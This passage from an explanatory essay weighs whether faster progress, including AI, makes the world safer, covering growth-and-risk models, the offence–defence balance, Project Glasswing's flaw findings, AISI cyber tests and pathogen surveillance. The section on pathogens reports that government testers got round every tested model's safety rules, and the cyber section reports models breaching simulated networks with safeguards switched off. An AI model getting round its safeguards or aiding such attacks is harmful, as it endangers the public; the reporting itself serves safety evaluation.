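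Advanced AI may carry both kinds of risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses this distinction in a model of AI development. In the model, slower research means more months at each level of ability, but also more time to learn how to make the next level safe.

### From "faster is safer" to a safest speed

The 2024 paper concludes that acceleration typically increases risk only if policy fails badly or if speed is itself a source of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the December revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, describe a risk-minimising growth rate that is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer. The new wording leaves open the possibility that growth above that rate would make them less safe.

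2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes the reasoning from the revised text. Going faster reduces state risk. If it also raises transition risk more than proportionally, the total risk is lowest at some finite speed, which is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that technology grows by 2% a year, state risk is 0.1% a year, and transition risk is 0.025% a year and rises with the square of the growth rate (ζ = 2). Doubling the level of technology then carries a cumulative risk of 0.043. At 4% growth the risk falls to its minimum of 0.035. At 8% it is back to 0.043, and at 20%, ten times the original speed, it is 0.090.

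In that world, 2% growth could be too slow while a century of progress in a decade would be too fast. The newsletter concludes more simply that people can escape risk by moving faster but not by waiting. That is true only while progress is slower than the safest speed, which nobody knows.

### Stopping is different from slowing down

If all the danger comes from introducing new technologies, the safest choice is to stop introducing them permanently. Slowing down may not reduce the total risk, since people still introduce every technology eventually, and it can even increase the risk if ζ is below 1.

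State risk, by contrast, continues when technology stops. If technology stopped at the simulation's present hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of survival would drop below 65% after about 430 years and keep falling towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than it is today, but people would probably have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if they repeated the century often enough, one of the standoffs would end in war.

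Stopping looks better over a shorter period. The simulated hazard rate is still rising, so a frozen world has a 97.5% chance of surviving the next 25 years, while a growing one has about a 96.8% chance. The online essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* describes the choice as a trade-off between two sets of risks and accepts that stopping is not always more dangerous.

Progress that never stops can also be too slow. Suppose technology advances without limit, but its percentage growth rate gradually declines, so that technology grows as a power of time. With the simulation's numbers, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if that power is greater than five. If technology grows only with the fourth power of time, people become richer and safer every century, but too slowly for humanity to survive indefinitely.

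A temporary pause is much less serious. Ten years at today's simulated hazard rate would add 0.01 to the cumulative risk and reduce the chance of survival from 65% to about 64.4%. People could offset that added risk by using the pause to make all later dangers just 2.5% smaller, but if they did nothing useful with it, the pause would only add risk.

### Does progress bring the end closer?

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord starts from the quality of people's lives rather than their chance of survival. He imagines moving everything forward by one year, including technology, the economy, institutions and moral values. Everyone after that would live in a slightly better world than they otherwise would have, which economists usually treat as a permanent gain.

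Ord objects that humanity will not last forever. If it ends on a fixed date, for example when an asteroid hits, advancing progress by a year means people skip a year at today's quality of life and get an extra year at the end, when life may be much better. But if progress itself leads to the end, perhaps through a weapon that somebody is bound to invent and use, the end also comes a year earlier, and people lose a year and get nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that gets better as it goes on, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

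The two cases can be combined. If p is the chance that the end date is fixed, the expected gain from moving progress forward by a year is

p × (value of a year at the end) − (value of a year now)

If life at the end will be ten times as good as it is now, advancing progress is worthwhile as long as there is more than a 10% chance that the end is outside people's control. Ord considers this a promising way to rescue the case for progress. But somebody would have to show that life will improve that much and that this chance is reasonably high.

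Natural disasters are the clearest examples of a fixed end, and they seem to be rare. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year, and they assume a hazard rate for human causes that is at least 870 times higher. On these figures, most of the danger comes from what people do, which makes Ord's worry harder to dismiss.

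Even when the danger comes from human activity, however, moving faster doesn't have to bring the end forward. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, the danger depends on how many years people spend with hazardous technology, so moving forward by a year skips a year of danger. Ord's self-inflicted ending is closer to the urn, where people draw the black ball after a certain number of draws, so drawing faster only gets them to it sooner. Ord agrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner about the logic, and they are mostly describing different kinds of risk.

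Ord says his argument leaves open whether progress is better than standing still, and that advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others could make humanity last longer. He objects that historians and economists have carefully shown how progress improved people's lives but haven't asked whether it also shortens the future. Their models usually hide this problem by assuming that growth goes on forever, so the lost year never appears in them.

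### Will the danger ever fall?

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity was in a time of perils, in which it had gained the power to destroy itself but was not yet wise or secure enough to avoid doing so. Philosophers including Derek Parfit and Ord took up the idea. If they are right, surviving the next few centuries could secure a very long future.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts it, arguing that people who believe the danger is high now have given surprisingly little evidence that it will become very low later. If it stays high, humanity doesn't have much of a future to protect. For example, if every century carried a one in six chance of existential catastrophe, a number chosen for illustration, humanity could expect to last about five more centuries. Removing all the danger from this century would add only one. According to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, later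 centuries might be much better than this one, but the improvements would have to outpace the growing risk that nobody will be alive to enjoy them.

Thorstad also criticised Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft for treating danger as a by-product of consumption. Consumption may explain climate change well, but people don't engineer deadly viruses because the public is consuming more. In the 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that others have mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it, and say that their new model withstands his criticism. In that model, technology raises danger directly, but danger can still fall if people spend enough on safety.

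They also have a reply that doesn't assume the danger will fall. If it never does, humanity is certain to destroy itself eventually, so faster progress can't reduce its chance of surviving forever. Humanity has such a chance only in worlds where the danger falls, and in those worlds speed helps if the main model is right.

This reply works only for people who care solely about surviving forever. Even if civilisation is certain to end, 10,000 more years of human life would be worth having. The paper itself shows that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy. If an extra pound keeps too much of its value as people get richer, the hazard rate rises and never falls back to a safe level, and faster growth makes that permanent danger arrive sooner.

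It is also unclear whether the Kuznets curve applies to existential risk. People who vote for cleaner air benefit from it themselves and can see the smog clear. When a country spends money to reduce the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone, most of the benefit goes to foreigners and people not yet born, and nobody can tell whether the spending prevented a catastrophe. Rich countries have cleaned up much of their smog, but global carbon emissions are still rising.

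Low spending on safety today could be either sensible patience or neglect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or very roughly a dollar in every $850,000 of its income. They think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out both the cost of regulation and any spending that also prevents smaller disasters. In their simulation, the ideal government makes no sacrifices for safety until about the middle of this century, which is why low spending now could be sensible. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have argued that it is neglect, since governments do far less than even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend.

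If governments are neglecting the danger, the argument that growth will make people more careful becomes much weaker. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy could reduce the benefit of acceleration or make it harmful. They add that slowing technology down would lower the total risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting, because slower growth also delays the time when people can afford to be careful.

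Competition can make such a failure last. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. When the market is large enough, the companies race even though they can expect success to leave them worse off. In the model, more resources always bring AGI sooner, but the size of the market determines whether they also make it more dangerous. A government in the simulation would spend extra wealth on more safety, but a company in a race may spend it on going faster.

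## Do faster solutions help defenders more than attackers?

A tool that finds flaws in software helps the owner fix them, but it also helps a thief break in. Research on a virus can lead to a vaccine or to a weapon. In cases like these, whether AI adds more danger than it removes (step 4) depends on whether defenders or attackers gain more from solving problems faster.

The offence–defence balance is the cost of attacking relative to the cost of defending against that attack. If an army has to spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1 in the defender's favour. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that researchers also use the term for how much damage attacks do or how strong the incentive to attack is. These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, AI might make cyberattacks cheaper but also help victims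 recover sooner, so there would be more attacks but each would do less harm.

### When both sides invest more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the balance between attackers and defenders often changes when both double their efforts. They imagine a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall achieves little because an army can go round it, so a complete wall is much more than twice as good as half. Before the Second World War, France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of forts, along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. Germany's invasion plan exploited the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed it.

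Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in software. They look at "zero days", which are flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's makers and users do not. Suppose a program has N flaws, attackers find A of them, defenders find D, and each side comes across flaws at random. On average, the number that only the attackers know about is

zero days = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attackers will have about 9 zero days, because the two sides will rarely find the same flaw. If each side finds 50, the attackers will have 25. But if each side finds 90, the number falls to 9, and if both find all 100, it falls to zero. So when both sides invest more in finding flaws, it helps the attackers at first and the defenders later.

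Attackers also have to work harder for each zero day. When defenders have found 50 of the 100 flaws, attackers must find two, on average, to get one that still works, and this rises to ten when defenders have found 90.

AI that makes everyone better at finding flaws has the same effect as more investment by both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to benefit in the end if their tools can find most of the flaws in a system faster than programmers add new ones. They are unsure who would benefit in the years before that. Attackers may gain first, as in the example. But two AI tools may be more likely to find the same flaws than two people working in their own ways, which would help defenders.

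The pattern appears when attackers have a limited number of places to attack, defenders can cover nearly all of them, and a defender who matches the attacker in one place wins there. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against drone swarms may meet these conditions, but missile defence probably doesn't.

Their software formula also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, although AI now helps programmers write many times more code than before. It treats a flaw as harmless as soon as a defender finds it, even if nobody has fixed it yet.

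### A discovery with no defence

There might be no defence to invest in against some inventions, such as the black ball in Bostrom's urn. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) calls a world vulnerable if reaching some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless people first change how they govern themselves. At present, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, countries can't reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, and a few people would cause mass destruction if they could.

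Nick Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment imagines that people could make a nuclear weapon at home from ordinary materials. Somebody would probably have destroyed a city before long, and then somebody else would have destroyed another. In reality, building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large facilities that governments can watch. This was lucky, because nobody knew it would be so hard until scientists worked out how such weapons could function.

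Bostrom also describes other dangerous technologies. Home biology kits might let anyone with basic training kill millions. A new weapon might give such an advantage to whoever strikes first that rival countries would be afraid to wait. A profitable industrial process might do terrible damage worldwide and be hard to regulate.

Bostrom claims only that a black ball may exist, not that anybody has found one. He thinks that making a vulnerable world safe would generally take far more preventive policing and global governance, but those powers could also make a dictatorship permanent.

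The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that people keep warning that small groups can do ever more harm with guns, germs, planes or computers, but that he has yet to see data showing such a trend. He also worries that planning around extreme cases leads to bad policy. His point about the data is fair, and it counts against the idea that the world is sliding gradually towards disaster. It counts less against the risk of a sudden, disastrous discovery, which nobody would expect to see in the data beforehand.

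Faster research would be less worrying if AI found a defence against each weapon as quickly as it found the weapon. But there may be no defence against a true black ball, or none that people could build in time.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Defenders can almost always make a software flaw harmless by correcting the code, but this takes several steps. Someone finds a possible flaw, and someone else checks that it is real and reports it to the people who look after the program's code, called maintainers. The maintainers write a correction, called a patch, test it and release it. Then everyone who uses the program has to install the new version. By convention, the finder keeps the details secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, so that users can update before attackers learn what to look for.

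In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It let about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public for fear of misuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that within a month the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser.

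Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The table shows the running totals for these searches, which Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November.

| What happened | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| AI flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm checked it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or a firm reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
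| The maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a patch | 629 |

AI has sped up the first stage far more than the later ones. Outside firms have checked only about a sixth of the findings, and maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of those reports without an outside check, so some of them may be mistaken.

By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported, or 14%. At the time, Anthropic expected many more patches soon because most of the reports were recent. Maintainers have since patched more flaws, but they have also received thousands more reports. The November total includes minor flaws as well as serious ones, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that maintainers are catching up. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

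The security expert Bruce Schneier is more critical. He found the small number of patches strange, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) he objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust its claims without seeing the details. Anthropic does publish a digital fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report, which lets outsiders confirm later that nobody has altered the record. But these findings are only about a fifth of the total, and until the details come out, a fingerprint doesn't show whether the flaw was important.

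VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, gives a lower count of fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic reveals most details in the ledger only after the period of secrecy ends, which may explain part of the gap. VulnCheck compares the 217 with all 37,966 findings, but nobody has yet checked most of those. Its point about duplicates is stronger, because Anthropic has had to mark more than 1,600 findings as copies of others. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94% of checked findings that proved real includes some that somebody had already reported and some that maintainers don't intend to fix.

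Checking AI-written security reports is now such a bottleneck that Anthropic's free scanner, launched in October, sends them without human review to open-source maintainers who agree. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version and judged only one invalid, though 11 were duplicates. A member of the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

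The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had a worse experience. According to VulnCheck, they rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being security flaws, classed six more as minor, and had nine still to assess. Both results can be correct, because a tester may confirm that a program misbehaves while its maintainer knows that no attacker could reach that part of the code. But sorting the reports still takes up the maintainer's time, which was already scarce.

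Companies that own their code can move much faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic service used AI to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They could decide for themselves what to fix and pay people to do it. An unpaid volunteer can ask AI to write a patch too, but still has to make sure it doesn't break something for thousands of other users.

### When finding isn't fixing

The gap between finding and fixing changes Garfinkel and Dafoe's result. Suppose that defenders fix only a share f of the flaws they find and that attackers can use any flaw they find that nobody has fixed. Their formula then becomes

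usable flaws = A × (1 − f × D / N)

The table again uses a program with 100 flaws and assumes attackers and defenders find the same number. The last column uses the 12% from Glasswing as an illustration.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable if defenders fix all they find | Usable if they fix half | Usable if they fix 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 80 |
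| 100 | 0 | 50 | 88 |

Better tools for both sides eventually help defenders only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find. Otherwise, every improvement shown in the table helps attackers. Glasswing's 12% is probably too pessimistic for the long run, since maintainers are still working through recent reports. It is too optimistic in one respect, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release the correction, even if nobody has installed it.

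Many people never install the fix for a known software flaw. UK ministers wrote to businesses in April 2026 that most successful cyberattacks still exploit simple weaknesses such as outdated software and weak passwords, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* (2026). An attacker doesn't need to find a new flaw if the target hasn't installed the fix for an old one.

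So far, attackers don't seem to have used many of the flaws that Anthropic's models found. VulnCheck counted 442 with a public identification number and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. That is reassuring about the first seven months, but it doesn't show what attackers with equally good tools could do with the flaws that remain secret and unpatched.

### How long does a head start last?

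Restricting access to the best models gives defenders time. In the example with 100 flaws, suppose defenders find 50 and fix all of them, but attackers with weaker tools find only 10. The attackers then have 5 usable flaws instead of 25. Even if defenders fix only 12% of what they find, the attackers have about 9 instead of 47.

The AI companies are trying to maintain that difference. Anthropic has widened access to Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that most customers receive the flaws the model finds in their code but can't instruct the model directly. OpenAI has limited access to the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra.

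But the lead may be short. In May Anthropic itself expected many companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how fast advanced models are improving at security tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend.

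AISI can't say how much better those models are, because they completed nearly all of its longest tasks, which would take an expert up to 12 hours. AISI also limits the computing each model can use to keep results comparable, which understates what the newest models can do.

AISI also builds practice networks that imitate a company's computers. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on one of them in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. Both models started with access to the network, and no one was defending it. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, and a rival's model came close about a month later.

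The institute then made a harder network with stronger security and no deliberate weakness. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. In results published on 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in just over five hours without human help. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The UK's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve the test until 2027.

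AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks, and again no human team was defending the network. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations, said the test doesn't prove that AI can break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said the practice network may be more secure than many real ones.

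Haigh advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days. Maintainers took an average of two weeks to produce a patch for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview, so installing updates faster isn't enough to meet his target. Organisations also need defences that don't depend on any one patch. Haigh's other suggestions include disconnecting systems that don't need the internet, watching for suspicious activity and keeping tested backups. He acknowledges that none of this advice is new.

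Well-funded companies can do these things, but a small hospital or town council may not be able to. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes that companies invest in defence. If only attackers invest, they gain. AI could therefore make the largest technology companies safer while organisations with old equipment and no security staff become easier targets.

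### A vaccine in 100 days

Pandemic defence also has to happen in stages, but more of them involve physical work. After COVID-19, the G7 countries and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, adopted a goal of having a vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat.

Designing a COVID-19 vaccine took far less time than getting one tested and approved. Scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Two days later, the American company Moderna and US government researchers had settled on the design of a vaccine, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days. The first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine was Britain, which approved one from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence was published.

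Researchers designed COVID-19 vaccines quickly because they had spent years studying related viruses and already knew which part of this one to target. They lack that knowledge for some diseases. They have been looking for an HIV vaccine for about four decades, and AI that finds the right target could help much more there than it could have with COVID-19.

Trials took longer because researchers had to wait for people to fall ill. Pfizer and BioNTech gave about 43,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a dummy injection, and reached their final result when 170 of the volunteers had caught COVID-19. AI can help researchers choose where to run a trial and analyse the results, but it can't make infections happen sooner. The vaccine's effect was also already large enough to show up clearly in the data, an advantage Amodei hopes AI will give other medicines.

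Manufacturers then have to make billions of doses and health workers have to inject them. A year after the first vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received a dose. The 100-day goal covers only the time until a vaccine is ready for authorisation, so a country could wait much longer for protection even if scientists met it.

The disease keeps spreading while a vaccine is being developed. Suppose infections double every four days and nobody tries to slow them. In 100 days they double 25 times, which turns one infection into about 34 million. If the outbreak were detected 12 days sooner, and work on the vaccine therefore began 12 days sooner, there would be one-eighth as many infections when the vaccine was ready. AI might therefore save more lives by spotting an unusual virus early than by designing the vaccine faster, but only if somebody is collecting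 samples for it to analyse.

### Does AI help people to make a pathogen?

Attackers have bottlenecks too. Biology involves practical skills that people usually learn from others in a laboratory, and reading instructions may not be enough.

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI could make up for a lack of laboratory experience. They divided 153 novices into a group with help from AI and a group without. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

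The result suggests that AI didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers. But so few people finished that the comparison is between about four successes and five. Even if AI had doubled the number of successes from five to ten, a trial this small could not have clearly distinguished the improvement from chance. The trial also used models from the middle of 2025, and AISI's later cyber results show how quickly other abilities have changed since then. And it tested beginners, so it doesn't show how much AI would help somebody who already has the practical skills.

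AISI has reported more worrying results. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised two years of British government testing in December 2025. AI systems did better than PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, and they helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been beyond them. The summary doesn't identify the tasks or give the number of people. The two findings may both be right, because a novice might succeed at one difficult step with help from AI and still fail to complete a long sequence.

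AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and these safeguards are improving. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules, but several hours to find one for a later generation. They still got round the rules of every system they tested. Several hours of expert work would deter a casual misuser, but not a determined group.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that biology already favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage. One reason is that being ahead in research may not protect anybody. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very good system for predicting how proteins behave might not easily find a cure for a poison that somebody designed with a weaker one. A head start is worth more in software, where a defender with the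 stronger model can find a flaw first and remove it.

### When one success is enough

Openness also helps defenders more in software than in biology. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes an argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire that publishing a program's code tends to help the people protecting it. Attackers would discover many of the flaws anyway, and publication prompts programmers to fix them. Someone who publishes a weakness in the human immune system can't expect anyone to fix it in the same way. Medicine might eventually provide protection, but attackers could use the information at once.

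A software patch also costs almost nothing to copy, so one maintainer can correct a flaw in a program that runs on billions of devices. The delay comes from the many organisations that have to test and install the patch. Every dose of a vaccine costs money to make and deliver, although vaccinated people may also protect those around them by passing on fewer infections. A virus can evolve to escape a vaccine, whereas a software flaw normally stays corrected once it has been patched.

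Cyberattacks and biological attacks differ most in what happens after they succeed. Most cyberattacks harm one organisation, which can often restore its systems from backups. AI-assisted attacks in 2026 hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, and all three still function. An attack on a power grid could do far more damage, but defenders would still be trying to repair a system that people designed. A contagious virus can spread far beyond its first victims without another successful attack.

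If one success is enough, stopping nearly every attempt may not be good enough. When each attempt has a probability q of getting through, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

As an illustration, suppose that defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. Now suppose that AI raises the defenders' chance of stopping each attempt to 99.9% but also lets ten times as many people try, so that there are 1,000 attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is still about 63%, because the tenfold rise in attempts cancels the tenfold fall in the defenders' failure rate.

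An organisation that faced the same attempts on its computers would be better off even if the number of attempts rose fivefold. If the original 100 attempts took a century, it would go from one successful attack a century to one every two centuries on average. For a virus that could kill most of humanity, the average matters less than whether an attack ever succeeds. Defenders can improve their odds by keeping the number of attempts low, for instance by controlling who can obtain dangerous materials. They can also stop a released virus from spreading far, so that one successful attack no longer leads to a catastrophe.

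## Can protective uses be made to arrive first?

If all research became twice as fast, inventions would still arrive in the same order. If someone could have made a new virus two years before scientists had a vaccine, they could still make it one year before. Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that protection arrives first. It is the main reply to the objection that faster progress may not be safer.

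The order of past inventions often owed a lot to chance. In his chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to cross the oceans before they had vaccines. Chinese writers described inoculation against smallpox as early as 1549. Sandberg thinks vaccines could have prevented the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas, though the newcomers would have had to share them.

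### From Bostrom to Buterin

In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed trying to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, and he developed the idea further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He also suggested that, as long as research continues, people will eventually gain every important ability that technology makes possible. If he is right, a ban can only delay a dangerous invention, but the delay is useful if protection arrives in the meantime.

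Sandberg looked at past bans and found that none was completely effective. The more successful ones covered technologies that needed large, visible facilities or that few people wanted. Countries agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them, and interest in them has stayed low. In the 1990s the US government failed to stop strong encryption from spreading, because anyone could copy the code. Training a leading AI model takes a huge data centre, which inspectors could find, but anyone who obtains the finished model can copy it, as with encryption code.

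In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned Bostrom's idea into advice for governments, research funders and companies. They recommend delaying or halting some risky technologies and speeding up three kinds of protective ones. Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does at a coal power station. Defensive technologies limit the harm without changing its source, as a sea wall does. Substitutes do the same job with less risk.

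Sandbrink and colleagues use solar power as their example of a successful substitute. According to Sandberg, a co-author, the price of a solar panel falls by 20% each time the total number shipped doubles, so it halves after just over three doublings. Governments that bought expensive panels early on therefore helped make later ones cheap. The group published a peer-reviewed version of its paper in 2024 under a new title, *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

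Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, added a political condition. In *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) and a sequel, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he argues for defensive acceleration (his "d/acc", which others write "def/acc"), which means building technologies that favour defence without giving more power to a central authority. A camera network that watched everyone for signs of bioterrorism might count as protective under Sandbrink and colleagues' definition, though they would also want governments to weigh its other effects. Buterin would reject it because it protects people only if those in charge can be trusted.

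Buterin illustrates what he wants instead with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, people carry pocket devices that can detect the new virus, and hospitals anywhere can make the vaccine from published instructions. Only 60% of people follow the basic advice on masks and staying at home, but that is enough to end the outbreak in two months. This response requires no coercion, but someone still has to pay for the air filters.

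### What a few months are worth

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, a paper from Forethought, apply the idea to AI itself. They want people to speed up three groups of AI applications:

- Epistemic tools help people see problems coming and think clearly about them. Examples include forecasting, fact-checking and help with hard moral questions.
- Coordination tools help people agree on what to do. They include systems that negotiate, check whether countries are keeping to a treaty, or look for weapons without exposing everyone's private data.
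- Risk-targeted tools deal with a particular danger. They include AI that does AI safety research, protects secret files from theft or watches for new pathogens.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt doubt that anyone could bring an important tool forward by decades. They think the gain might be only weeks or months for products that companies already want to sell, but many months or even years for neglected ones.

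Even a short lead may matter, because AI's abilities change quickly. AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continues, a defender with a six-month lead could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as an attacker could. A few months could also decide whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses.

But a tool that arrives first doesn't help until people put it to use. Suppose that AI able to help design a dangerous virus arrives in 24 months, and software that can spot an unfamiliar virus in sewage arrives in 27. Health agencies then need 12 months to build the sampling stations. From the arrival of the dangerous AI until the network is finished, the hazard rate is 0.2% a month. The numbers are illustrative, and the example generously assumes that the finished network removes the danger completely.

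| What changes | Danger arrives (month) | Protection works (month) | Months exposed | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 39 | 15 | 3.0% |
| All AI progress is twice as fast | 12 | 25.5 | 13.5 | 2.7% |
| The protective software comes four months sooner | 24 | 35 | 11 | 2.2% |
| Agencies build the stations in advance | 24 | 27 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Sooner software and stations built in advance | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0% |

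Doubling the speed of AI barely helps, because construction still takes just as long. Getting the software four months sooner helps more, but protection will arrive before the danger only if the stations are ready.

### Speeding up pathogen surveillance

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four ways to speed up a chosen application, and disease surveillance shows how each could work. A city's sewage contains genetic material from viruses that people there are carrying. Laboratories usually test it for known viruses. AI could also look for an unfamiliar genetic sequence that is becoming more common, which might be the first sign of a new disease.

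Developers would first need better data and a way to evaluate the system. Years of sewage samples from many cities would teach it what is normal in each season. To score it, developers could add traces of a simulated outbreak to old data and count the days until the system detected it. With a good score as the target, they could train the system automatically. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that training for one task can improve a system's performance on others. Training a system to detect outbreaks is fairly safe in this respect, but training it to predict which mutations help a virus spread could also help someone make a more dangerous virus.

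Engineers can build software around a general AI model to suit it to a particular task. Suppose 1,000 stations each take a sample every day, and one healthy sample in 1,000 sets off a false alarm. Officials would get about one false alarm a day and soon start ignoring them. If the software automatically ordered a second test after each alarm, and that test was just as accurate and made independent mistakes, false alarms would fall to about one every three years. The next generation of AI may make this software obsolete, but the software would still be worth building if it worked during a dangerous year.

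Computing power also has to go to protective work. As AI takes over more research, the people who control the computers will increasingly decide which fields advance. A government could pay for computing time to analyse sewage samples, or persuade an AI company to set some aside. Access to computing probably matters less for sewage surveillance than for AI safety research, because collecting and sequencing the samples is likely to cost more than the computing.

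Finally, someone has to remove the barriers to adoption. A mayor may not want to publish a result that could drive away tourists, and residents may worry about what else sewage testing could reveal about them. Privacy protections, a trusted organisation to run the network and an agreement about who acts on an alarm could save time later. None of these requires better AI, so people can start on them now.

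Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) explains why Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer speeding up good tools to slowing down bad ones. Slowing a technology means opposing the people who want it, and if one company gives it up, another can take its place. *Thinking Out Loud*, an online discussion of safety technologies, quotes Sandbrink and colleagues, who warn that delay may be difficult unless one developer, or a few working together, leads the field.

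Speeding up a protective tool takes only one willing funder. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 foundations each have a 10% chance of backing a good project. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. By the same calculation, if 20 laboratories could each run a dangerous experiment and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is worth the risk, the chance that at least one goes ahead is also about 88%.

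### Telling protection from danger

That freedom is useful only if people can tell which projects are protective. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, reportedly said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces reflect radar waves. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop stealth aircraft.

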